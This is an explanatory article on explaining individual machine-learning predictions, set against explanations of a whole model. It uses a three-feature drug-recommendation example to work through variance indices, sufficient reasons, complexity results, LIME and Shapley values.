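# Explaining individual predictions and personalised recommendations

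## What does it mean to explain a single prediction, and who needs it?

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the outputs of computer models understandable to people. Much of it concerns models that score how likely a patient is to fall ill, a borrower to default, or a defendant to be arrested again. Hospitals, banks and courts use such scores when making decisions about people, who may reasonably want to know where their scores came from.

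A *model* here is a rule that takes in information about a case and returns an output. Each item of information, such as age, a blood value or the number of earlier arrests, is a *feature*. In machine learning, developers produce the rule by *training* rather than writing it by hand. They collect past cases with known outcomes and run an algorithm that adjusts the rule until its outputs match those outcomes well. The trained model can then return a *prediction* for a new case whose outcome nobody knows yet.

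A *recommendation* goes beyond a prediction by proposing an action, such as giving a drug, refusing a loan or inspecting a house. Often it is made just by applying a cut-off to a predicted score. But a good forecast of how a patient will fare does not show what a treatment would change. Patients on oxygen die more often than other patients, and a model can predict this correctly, yet taking the oxygen away would not save them. The van der Schaar Lab, a research group that develops machine learning for medicine, notes that most models forecast outcomes in line with their training data and do poorly at predicting what would happen under a different treatment. Because training minimises prediction error, even a fully transparent model gives its reader no causal understanding, as *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) points out.

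### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

Some models are short enough to read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anybody with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, and a judge could apply them by hand. On the same data, the rules make about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that needs more than 130 inputs.

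Rudin calls a model a *black box* if it is too complicated for anyone to follow, as large neural networks are, or if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS is secret, but its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company published it.

The usual remedy for a black box is a *post-hoc explanation*, computed after training, typically by feeding the model many inputs and fitting a simpler model to its outputs. LIME and SHAP are the best-known tools. Because the explanation is separate from the model, the two can disagree. Rudin argues that they must disagree somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model on every case would be a readable version of it, and nobody would need the original. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a person who receives one explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

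Rudin advises people to stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions, arguing that readable models lose little or no accuracy when the features are meaningful. Some recent evidence leans the other way. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) scores models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The black box reached 0.917 and a readable model 0.900, so the black box ordered 17 more pairs correctly in every thousand. Whether that difference matters depends on how serious an error would be. A predictor rebuilt from only the black box's SHAP explanations reached 0.895, so the explanations carried nearly as much information about the task as the readable model did. As the paper acknowledges, this comparison does not measure whether anyone could understand the explanations.

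### One case or all of them

A *whole-model explanation* (called "global" in the literature) is an account of how a model behaves across all the cases its developers intend it for. A *single-prediction explanation* ("local") is an account of why the model gave a particular output for a particular case. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions of the two that differ in exactly one place.

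Let $f$ be the black box, and let $\mathcal{T}$ be a stock of candidate explanations, such as rule lists of various lengths. For any region $A$ of the possible inputs, $L(T, f, A)$ measures how badly a candidate $T$ reproduces the outputs of $f$ on that region. A second measure, $\Omega(T)$, counts how complex $T$ is, for instance by its number of rules. Then $T$ is an explanation of $f$ on $A$ if

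$$L(T, f, A) \le \inf_{T' \in \mathcal{T}} L(T', f, A) + \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \Omega(T) \le \kappa.$$

In words, $T$ must fit the black box on that region almost as well as the best candidate could, with $\varepsilon$ as the slack, and its complexity must stay below a ceiling $\kappa$. For a whole-model explanation, $A$ is the entire relevant input space. For a single-prediction explanation of a case $x^*$, it is the ball

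$$B_r(x^*) = \{x : d(x, x^*) \le r\},$$

that is, all cases within distance $r$ of the one in question. If the features are yes/no answers, the distance $d$ can be the number of answers on which two cases differ.

The ball is useful because a complicated function can be simple inside it, much as a curve looks straight under a magnifying glass. A model that would take hundreds of rules to describe in full may need only one or two around a particular patient, but those rules aren't guaranteed to hold for anyone outside the ball.

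The definition doesn't specify the right radius $r$ for a patient or a borrower. At $r = 0$ the ball contains only the case itself, and a model that returns the same output for everybody fits it perfectly while explaining nothing. As $r$ grows, the explanation of a single prediction becomes an explanation of the whole model. The first condition also compares $T$ only with its rivals, so the least bad candidate qualifies even if they all fit badly. For this reason, it is worth asking for the error along with the explanation. The degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes is its *faithfulness*.

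Some explanations are broader than an explanation of one person's prediction but narrower than an explanation of the whole model. *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (Stiglic, Kocbek and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that produced if-then rules for a neural network trained on data about depression. The tool gave one set of rules for the whole model and another organised around exercise and smoking, which a patient and a doctor can do something about.

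*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, observes that the text of a readable model explains both the whole model and its individual predictions. The full list of arrest rules explains the whole model, and applying the rules to one person explains a single prediction. For example, a nineteen-year-old man with no record meets the first condition, so the model predicts an arrest without using the remaining rules.

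Phillips and colleagues define an explanation much more loosely, as evidence, support or reasoning related to an output or to the process behind it. This includes forms that do not look like a stand-in model, such as a set of numbers that divides a score among the features, or a statement that an applicant with $1,000 less debt would have got the loan. They also separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. If a bank's model rejects a sound borrower, an explanation can still describe correctly how it did so, and that may be the most useful kind of explanation for the borrower.

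### Who asks, and what they ask

*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) draws on more than a hundred projects with public bodies. Its running example shows how much the audiences' questions differ. Many US police departments use models to identify the officers most at risk of misconduct or unjustified force over the next year, so that the department can offer them counselling, training or a change of duties.

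The *developer* who builds the system asks whether the model has learned something it should not have. For example, a department may rule that an incident was unjustified only long after it happened. If the training data include the full incident record, the model can learn to use the ruling, which will not exist yet when the system makes a real prediction. The developer can spot this mistake if an explanation ranks the status of the case among the most important features.

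A *policymaker* decides whether the department should use the model at all. Here that is a ranking officer; elsewhere it is a regulator or a health authority. Policymakers need to know whether the model as a whole works in a reasonable way. They can judge a factor like "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years", but not one like "positive first principal component of arrest data".

The *professional* acts on the output. In this case that means internal affairs staff, and in others a doctor or a loan officer. Professionals need to know whether to follow the model for the person in front of them, and this is pressing when the outcome is rare, because even a useful model can be wrong about most of the cases it flags. Suppose that 5% of homes contain a lead hazard and that 30% of the homes a model flags turn out to have one. Inspectors who follow the model find hazards six times as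 often as inspectors who pick homes at random, but they still find nothing on 70% of their visits. An explanation is useful if it helps them to spot some of those visits in advance. It may also suggest what to do. If an officer's score is based on a long run of high-stress dispatches, quieter duties are an obvious thing to try, although a factor that the model relies on may not cause the outcome it predicts.

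The *subject* is the person the prediction is about, here the flagged officer. Subjects ask why the model picked them, whether the data about them are right, and what they could change. *Recourse* is what a subject can do to get a better decision next time, so it can include reducing a debt but not lowering their age.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division, with auditors in place of policymakers. It matches whole-model explanations to developers and auditors, and single-prediction explanations to professionals and subjects. This is a sensible default, but people often need the other kind of explanation. A developer may start debugging from one bizarre output, and a patient may care more about how often the model errs than about how it reached this particular result. The same person can also hold several roles, as when a developer audits a model.

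People also phrase the question in different ways. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) lists "why", "why not" and "what if" among the common forms, and each needs a different sort of answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that no current method can serve all these purposes at once, partly because some questions concern the training data, or how the model and data interact, more than the model itself. Being able to read a model does not guarantee an answer either, as *GFGE* (2026) points out about transparent models in general. For example, a nineteen-year-old defendant could read all the arrest rules and still not learn why his age should count against him.

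### Trust, trustworthiness and calibrated trust

People often promote explanations as a way to build trust, but whether this is good depends on whether the system deserves that trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes *trust* from *trustworthiness*. A person trusts a model if they believe it will do what it is supposed to do and accept the risk that it will not. A model is trustworthy if it is capable of doing what it is supposed to do. People can therefore trust a model that is not trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is.

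On this account, trust is always trust in something specific, and the person trusting must have something to lose. When a bank uses a credit score, the loan officer risks a default and the applicant risks being refused a deserved loan. If using the score means the bank rarely approves bad risks but refuses many good ones, the score could merit the officer's trust but not the applicant's.

*Calibrated trust* is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong. The idea comes from research on automation. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) recounts that Lee and See used the term for confidence that matches what a system can and cannot do. Too much trust leads people to follow bad outputs, and too little leads them to reject good ones. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate how an explanation might help. Suppose a model is right half the time on a yes/no question, no better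 than chance, and a user learns from an explanation that it tends to be right about one group of applicants and wrong about another. The model is no more accurate than before, but the user now knows when to believe it.

Jacovi and colleagues add that trust is *warranted* only if the model's trustworthiness caused it. A doctor who trusts a diagnostic tool because the screen looks polished has unwarranted trust, even if the tool is excellent. Researchers can test for warranted trust by making the model worse and seeing whether trust falls. Some do, but *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that these experiments usually measure how often people follow the model, which is reliance, not trust. For example, a nurse may follow advice she doubts because the hospital requires it.

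Asking people directly also has problems. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed fifteen predictions about skin lesions to each of 418 people, a representative British sample, who rated how far they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. Participants hardly distinguished between the three. A survey that finds "more trust" after an explanation may therefore have measured little more than a belief that the model is accurate.

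### A model that recommends a drug

An invented model with three features is small enough to check by hand. It recommends for or against a drug based on whether marker A in the patient's blood is high, whether marker B is high, and whether the disease is type I or type II. Among the patients it is used for, each feature is equally likely to take either value, and the three features are independent.

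The model's score depends only on marker A in type I disease and only on marker B in type II. The score is 2 if the relevant marker is high and 0 otherwise, and the model recommends the drug when the score is 2. These rules describe what the model computes, but not whether the drug works.

Ana has type I disease, and both her markers are high. Because her disease is type I, only marker A counts. It is high, so her score is 2 and the model recommends the drug.

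## Why does an explanation of the whole model not explain one prediction?

A common way to explain a whole model is to rank its features by the share of the variation in its output that each one accounts for. In the drug model, disease type ranks last, with a share of zero, even though it determines which marker matters for each patient.

Half of all patients score 2 and half score 0, so the mean score is 1, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is also 1. Among patients with a high marker A, those with type I disease all score 2, while those with type II average 1 because their marker B is as likely to be high as low. The whole group therefore averages 1.5, and by the same reasoning patients with a low marker A average 0.5. Learning marker A moves the expected score half a point up or down, which accounts for $0.5^2 = 0.25$ of the variance. Marker B accounts for another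 0.25. Learning the disease type doesn't change the expected score, since both types average 1.

That leaves half the variance. It comes from *interactions*, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Let $a$ and $b$ be $+1$ for a high marker and $-1$ for a low one, and let $t$ be $+1$ for type I and $-1$ for type II. Then

$$\text{score} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b + \tfrac{1}{2}at - \tfrac{1}{2}bt.$$

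Because the features are independent and take each value equally often, each of the four terms after the 1 contributes a quarter of the variance, equal to the square of its coefficient. Disease type appears in two of these terms, but always multiplied by a marker.

Statisticians call these shares *Sobol' indices*. A feature's first-order index is the share it accounts for alone, and its total index adds all its interactions with other features. Disease type has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.5, while each marker has 0.25 and 0.5. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) explains that a large gap between the two indices indicates strong interactions. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) sensibly treats a feature as important if its first-order index is large and unimportant if its total index is small. A first-order index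 of zero does not show that a feature is unimportant, so it is not a good reason to drop disease type from the model.

Neither index describes Ana, though. For her, $a$, $b$ and $t$ are all $+1$, so marker B adds half a point through its own term and removes half a point through its interaction with disease type. If her marker B were low, both contributions would change sign and still cancel. Changing marker B alone would therefore not change her score, although over all patients it matters exactly as much as marker A. A patient who differs from Ana only in having a low marker B also scores 2. With type II disease, this patient would score 0, even though disease type has a first-order index of zero. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) treats Sobol' indices as a powerful measure of global importance that does not provide local explanations.

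### How averages hide interactions

The same thing happens with other whole-model summaries, because most of them are averages. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model's output contains the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is $+1$ for half the cases and $-1$ for the other half. Raising $x_1$ by one unit adds 3 to the output in one half and subtracts 3 in the other, so the average effect is zero even though every case is affected.

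*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) calls this problem *aggregation bias*. One response is to draw a separate curve for each person, showing how the output would change with the feature, instead of only the average curve. Another is to split the cases into regions and explain each one separately, as Herbinger's group does and as *Regional Explanations* (2026) does with the R-LOCO method. Splitting the drug model by disease type works perfectly. Among type I patients, marker A accounts for all the variance and marker B for none, which is also true of Ana. Real models rarely split so cleanly, and an algorithm has to search for the regions.

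An average also doesn't show whether an effect is large for a few people or small for everyone. Suppose one blood value adds ten percentage points to the predicted risk of one person in a hundred and nothing to anyone else's, while another adds a tenth of a point to everybody's. Both have the same average effect, but a doctor treating that one person would want to know about the ten points.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, to explain a mortality model's prediction for every person in the data. Many medical test values had little importance overall but a very large effect for a few people. These rare effects always raised the predicted risk. The paper's interpretation is that there are many ways to die abnormally early and few ways to live abnormally long. The model also added more risk for a systolic blood pressure of 180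 when the person was young than when they were old, so no single number for the effect of blood pressure would be right for both.

A feature can also matter greatly to a model in general but have little influence on particular predictions. *FLEX* (2025), which compares importance over a whole dataset with importance in one part of it, allows for this possibility for a model of accident severity and a particular group of accidents. A bank could truthfully tell a refused applicant that income is the most important factor in its model, even if income had nothing to do with that refusal.

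### From one case to the whole model

It is just as easy to mistake an explanation of one prediction for a description of the whole model. A correct explanation of Ana's recommendation is that only marker A counts, and someone who has seen only her case might assume this is true for every patient. They would predict the score correctly for six of the eight possible kinds of patient, namely all those of type I and those of type II whose markers are both high or both low, so the mistaken rule would pass most casual checks. It fails for type II patients with one high marker and one low.

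More explanations help, but a person cannot read thousands of them. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) describes a way to choose a few that can represent the rest. The method relies on explanations that are small models, such as a weighted sum fitted around one case, because these can also make predictions for other cases.

The procedure begins by computing several hundred single-prediction explanations. It then applies each explanation $g_i$ to each case $x_j$ and records the error $\ell(g_i(x_j), f(x_j))$ against the output of the black box $f$. An explanation covers a case if this error is at most some tolerance $\varepsilon$. For a chosen set $S$ of explanations, the *coverage* is the proportion of the $n$ cases that at least one member covers:

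$$C(S, \varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\left|\left\{j : \min_{i \in S} \ell(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)) \le \varepsilon\right\}\right|.$$

Finding the best set of a given size is hard, so the algorithm adds one explanation at a time, always the one that increases coverage most. This method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage for that size, and in the experiments it came close to the best. Other versions minimise the average error, or balance error against coverage. Each case then gets the chosen explanation that fits it best.

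Over twelve datasets, about five explanations were often enough to imitate the black box as well as the full set of 500. In one example from particle physics, a model that tells two kinds of particle jet apart had 500 explanations, which the procedure reduced to four. These agreed with physical theory. The results were less favourable on the Adult dataset, where a single weighted sum for the whole model covered only about 60% of people, yet imitated the black box on new people better than even the full set of local explanations did. One likely reason is that new people have no explanations of their own, so the experiments used the explanation for the most similar person in the training data, which can easily be the wrong one.

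For the drug model, such a summary can leave out disease type. Two explanations, "the score is 2 if marker A is high" and "the score is 2 if marker B is high", cover all patients without error. Disease type matters only for deciding which explanation applies to whom, and the procedure doesn't state a rule for that. Seppäläinen and his co-authors acknowledge that the main limitation of their method is that it ignores where in the data each explanation applies. Both of Ana's markers are high, so both explanations give her the correct score of 2. A procedure that considers only the error on her case could even assign her the explanation about marker B, which is false of her.

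### Sufficient reasons

Attributions and weighted sums say how much each feature matters. A different kind of explanation lists the facts that were enough to produce the output. A *sufficient reason* for a case $x$ is a set $S$ of features such that, if they keep the values they have in $x$, the output stays the same whatever values the others take:

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible case } z,$$

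where $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $z$. The reason is *minimal* if no feature can be removed from it.

Ana's recommendation has two minimal sufficient reasons. A high marker A together with type I disease is enough, because the recommendation then doesn't depend on marker B. Two high markers are also enough, because the type of disease then makes no difference. Both are correct and complete explanations of the same recommendation, but only the first mentions the type of her disease. Marker A is in both, and it is the only feature that would reverse the recommendation if it changed alone.

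*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses a similar logic to sort features into four groups: the feature is enough by itself, the other features are enough without it, both are true, or the feature and the others are enough only together. For guaranteeing Ana's recommendation, marker A is in the last group. Her remaining features are enough if either marker B or disease type is missing, but not if both are. A list that scores features one at a time could mark both as dispensable, even though at least one of them is needed.

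The number of minimal reasons for a decision can be enormous. If a bank approves anyone who passes at least ten of twenty checks, and an applicant passes all twenty, then any ten of those checks form a minimal sufficient reason, which makes 184,756 possible reasons. The bank could truthfully give any of them, perhaps choosing one that leaves out a check it would rather not discuss.

A *global* sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the model's output in every case. In the drug model, it must contain all three features, because marker A can change the output for type I patients, marker B for type II patients, and disease type for anyone whose markers differ. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, proved that a model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, provided its output varies at all. It consists of every feature that can,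 by itself, change the output in at least one case. This set is easy to define but often uninformative. For the drug model, it shows that all three features matter but not how they combine.

### Which explanation is harder to compute?

Bassan and his co-authors used computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, to test whether explaining one prediction is always easier than explaining the whole model. The task was to find the smallest sufficient reason, for models whose inputs are yes/no answers. A problem is solvable in *polynomial time* if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, all known methods can need time that grows exponentially, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this. A $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problem is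 probably even harder.

| Model | Smallest reason for one case | Smallest reason for the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |

A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. To explain the decision for one applicant, an algorithm can calculate what each feature contributes, then select the most influential features until the rest could not change the decision, whatever their values. To explain the whole model, it has to check whether a feature with a small weight could ever change a decision. This depends on whether some combination of the other weights falls just short of the threshold, and finding one is a classic computationally hard problem.

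A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input and gives an output at the end of each branch. Explaining one prediction is harder than explaining the whole tree, because a prediction can have exponentially many minimal reasons (sufficient sets of features from which none can be removed). These reasons differ in length, and any of them may be the shortest. The whole tree has only one minimal reason, which an algorithm can find by trying to remove each feature in turn, in any order, and checking pairs of branches. A neural network as a whole also has only one minimal reason, but merely checking whether a set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete.

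Whether it is harder to explain one prediction or the whole model depends on the question. For example, you can check whether a yes/no feature is necessary for one output of a neural network by changing that feature and running the network again. Checking whether the feature is necessary in every case is harder, because that problem is coNP-complete.

### Reasons that allow exceptions

Strict sufficient reasons rule out every exception, however unlikely, so they are often too long to use. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) study a looser version, in which a set of features counts as a reason if the output stays the same with at least a chosen probability, say 70%, when the other features vary at random. For the whole model, the average of this probability over all cases must meet that threshold.

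Loosening the requirement creates a new difficulty for a single case, because adding a true fact can make the explanation worse. Of the patients who share Ana's high marker B, 75% get the recommendation. Of those who also share her type I disease, only 50% do, because their output depends entirely on marker A. Averaged over all patients, however, adding disease type to marker B raises the probability of matching a patient's own output from 62.5% to 75%. The probability rises for type II patients, since marker B now settles their output, while the gains and losses among type I patients cancel. Bassan's team proved that the average never falls when a feature is added, for any model.

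The obvious search method starts with all the features and removes them one at a time while the probability stays high enough. For the whole model, the search can stop once no single feature can be removed, because no group of features can be removed either. For one case, this may be too early, because removing a second feature can raise the probability again. Removing marker A from Ana's full description lowers the probability from 100% to 50%, but removing disease type as well brings it back to 75%. For decision trees with independent features, finding a minimal set of features that keeps the probability high enough takes polynomial time for the whole model and is NP-hard for a single case. The same difference in difficulty exists for neural networks if the whole-model explanation covers the rows of a fixed dataset.

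Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object that any dataset with many features covers only a tiny fraction of the possible cases, so an explanation that fits the dataset may miss the model's logic elsewhere. Their method covers all combinations of feature values and rests on a formula that connects sufficient reasons to the variance calculation. For a yes/no output coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the average probability for a set of features is $(1 + W)/2$, where $W$ is the mean square of the expected output given those features. In the drug model, $W$ is the features' share of the variance. Marker A alone has a share of 0.25, which gives 62.5%, and any two features have a share of 0.5, which gives 75%.

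The formula also shows how a search for whole-model explanations can fail if it adds features one at a time, because a feature that helps only in combination with others seems useless at first. Koriche and Bounia built an artificial model, the Synergy Trap, in which one feature helps alone and the others help only as a complete group. One-at-a-time selection got stuck in 28 of 30 runs with three or more features, while their method found the right answer every time. On nine real datasets the difference was small. One-at-a-time selection found the best set in 211 of 270 runs, against 246 for their method, and was never more than about two percentage points from the best. It also took under a second, while their method took minutes.

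One of those datasets was COMPAS, which describes criminal defendants. The best three facts for predicting a neural network's output were whether the defendant was over 31, whether they were under 25, and whether they had more than two prior offences. Two defendants who match on all three get the same prediction about 86% of the time. These facts describe the model compactly, but a particular defendant may be among the exceptions. The calculation also treats the features as independent, so it includes imaginary defendants who are both over 31 and under 25.

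### What the hardness results mean in practice

Complexity results describe how computation grows in the worst case, and many models in use are small. Anybody can find Ana's sufficient reasons by listing eight kinds of patient. The results also concern particular kinds of explanation and don't show how hard it is to compute an attribution. Even for sufficient reasons, the hard part is often finding the shortest one. With a decision tree, a hospital can quickly give a patient a strict reason that contains nothing superfluous, but it can't promise that no shorter one exists.

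*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) shows that for large neural networks and some common kinds of sufficient reason, even finding one close to the shortest is hard. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a result much shorter than the full list of features.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, measured how long it takes to compute verified explanations for pictures of handwritten digits. They used a weaker requirement, under which the pixels outside the explanation may change only by a limited amount. For a network with 20 non-linear units, their fastest method took 21 seconds per picture. For one with about 230,000 units, it took around four hours, and the explanation contained 452 of the 784 pixels, too many to be very informative. The explanation was this long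 partly because the method keeps every pixel that it cannot prove irrelevant within a time limit. When they separated these unresolved pixels from those for which they had found a change that altered the prediction, the computation took about 75 minutes and left 207 pixels in the second, more informative group.

Models of patients or borrowers usually have far fewer features than a picture has pixels. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested an earlier tool, VeriX, on networks with 200 units per layer. VeriX failed on most of the image tasks but performed well on the medical datasets.

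## How are explanations of single predictions computed?

LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual search are among the most widely used ways to explain a single prediction. All four change some of a person's features, run the model again and summarise how the output changes. They differ in which changes they make and how they summarise the results, so they explain Ana's recommendation differently even though her model has only three features. They produce an explanation for any model, but Günther, Szabados and colleagues prove in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) that the explanation may reveal nothing of substance about a complicated one.

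### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates the model around one case with a weighted sum.

The user first chooses an *interpretable representation*, meaning the human-readable units in which to state the explanation. For a text, these can be the words it contains, even if the model itself works with numerical codes that nobody can read. For a picture, they can be patches of similar pixels. LIME then makes many altered copies of the case by switching off randomly chosen units, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches, and runs the model on each copy. A copy $z$ of the case $x$ gets the weight

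$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as copies become less similar to the original. Finally, LIME looks for the weighted sum $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2,$$

where $f$ is the black box and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which units are still on. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects a fixed number of units with a method called Lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero, and then fits the coefficients of those that remain.

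In the drug model each feature has only one other value, so switching it off means changing it to that value. There are only eight possible patients, so we can use all of them instead of a random sample. If they all have equal weight, the coefficient for marker A is the average score of patients who share Ana's high value minus the average score of those who don't, which is $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$. Marker B also gets 1, and disease type gets $1 - 1 = 0$.

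Now suppose the fit uses only Ana and the three patients who differ from her in one feature. Lowering marker A takes the score from 2 to 0, while changing marker B or the disease type leaves it at 2. The coefficients are then (2, 0, 0), and they fit all four patients exactly.

Intermediate settings give intermediate answers. If $D$ is ordinary straight-line distance, each additional change multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor $\lambda = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$, and the coefficients work out as

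$$\left(\frac{2}{1+\lambda},\ \frac{2\lambda}{1+\lambda},\ 0\right).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, marker A gets 1.33 and marker B gets 0.67. So marker B can look as important as marker A or almost irrelevant, depending on a setting that Ana and her doctor will probably never see.

Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledge that a model may be so nonlinear near a case that no weighted sum fits it well, and they suggest measuring and reporting the error on the altered copies. This would reveal the poor fit in the wide neighbourhood, where the coefficients (1, 1, 0) predict a score of 1 for every patient with one high marker and one low, although the model never returns a 1. But in the narrow neighbourhood the error is zero, even though the explanation is wrong about a type II patient with a high marker A and a low marker B, who is only two changes away from Ana.

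With more features, LIME has to sample its copies, so two runs can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned of several such sources of uncertainty. *Regional Explanations* adds that the width $\sigma$ is hard to choose when there are many features, and cites a proof by Garreau and von Luxburg that a bad choice can make an important feature's coefficient vanish.

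Some uses of explanations don't need precise coefficients, though. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer can see that something is wrong with this classifier even if the coefficient of "Posting" is slightly off.

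### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built on earlier applications of this idea to machine learning and called its version SHAP. SHAP treats the features as players and divides among them the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output.

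Let $v(S)$ be the output one would expect if one knew only the features in the set $S$. With $M$ features in total, the *Shapley value* of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The difference in square brackets is how much the expected output changes when one learns feature $i$ after the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is therefore the average of this change over all orderings.

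For Ana, the expected score starts at 1, the average for all patients. It becomes 1.5 if one learns only that marker A is high, 1.5 if one learns only that marker B is high, and stays at 1 if one learns only that she has type I disease. Marker A together with either other feature gives 2. Marker B together with disease type gives 1, because the score then depends entirely on the unknown marker A. There are six orders:

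| Order of revealing | Marker A | Marker B | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, type | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| A, type, B | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| B, A, type | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| B, type, A | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| type, A, B | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| type, B, A | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

The Shapley values (0.75, 0.25, 0) add up to 1, which is Ana's score of 2 minus the average of 1. Disease type gets zero because it raises the expected score in one order and lowers it by the same amount in another.

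Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only division of the difference that satisfies three conditions. The parts add up to the whole, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. The result takes $v$ as given, so it doesn't show that an expected output is the right thing to divide, or how to calculate one. People nevertheless often present it as a reason to prefer SHAP.

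The number of sets $S$ doubles with every additional feature, so a model with 30 features has more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's *Kernel SHAP* avoids going through them all by fitting a weighted sum to a sample of sets, much as LIME does with altered copies. A set gets the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must match both the average output and the actual prediction. In the drug model, the other six sets each have a weight of one third, and the best fit is again (0.75, 0.25, 0). Kernel SHAP differs from LIME mainly in its weights and in averaging over the features outside the set instead of switching them off.

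### Averaging over correlated features

The drug model's features are independent, so learning that marker B is high tells you nothing about marker A. Real blood values tend to be correlated, and then there are two ways to work out an expected output. *Conditional* averaging fills in the unknown features from people who share the known ones. *Marginal* averaging fills them in from everybody, whatever the known features are:

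$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

As Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out, the two agree only when the features are independent.

Suppose that 90% of patients with one high marker also have the other one high, and that nothing else about the patients or the model changes. Marginal averaging still gives Ana (0.75, 0.25, 0). Conditional averaging gives (0.55, 0.45, 0), because a high marker B is now good evidence of a high marker A. Marker B gains credit even though the model uses it as before. Marginal averaging avoids this, but it runs the model on unlikely patients. When marker A is fixed as high, half of the made-up patients have a low marker B, compared with only 10% of real patients with a high marker A.

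Conditional averaging can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives a simple example, a model that returns its first feature and ignores a second one correlated with it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in US health survey data in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. Their model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional Shapley values gave some of the credit to body mass index, which was not in the model. The researchers suggest that this effect could help to show that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its developers left out.

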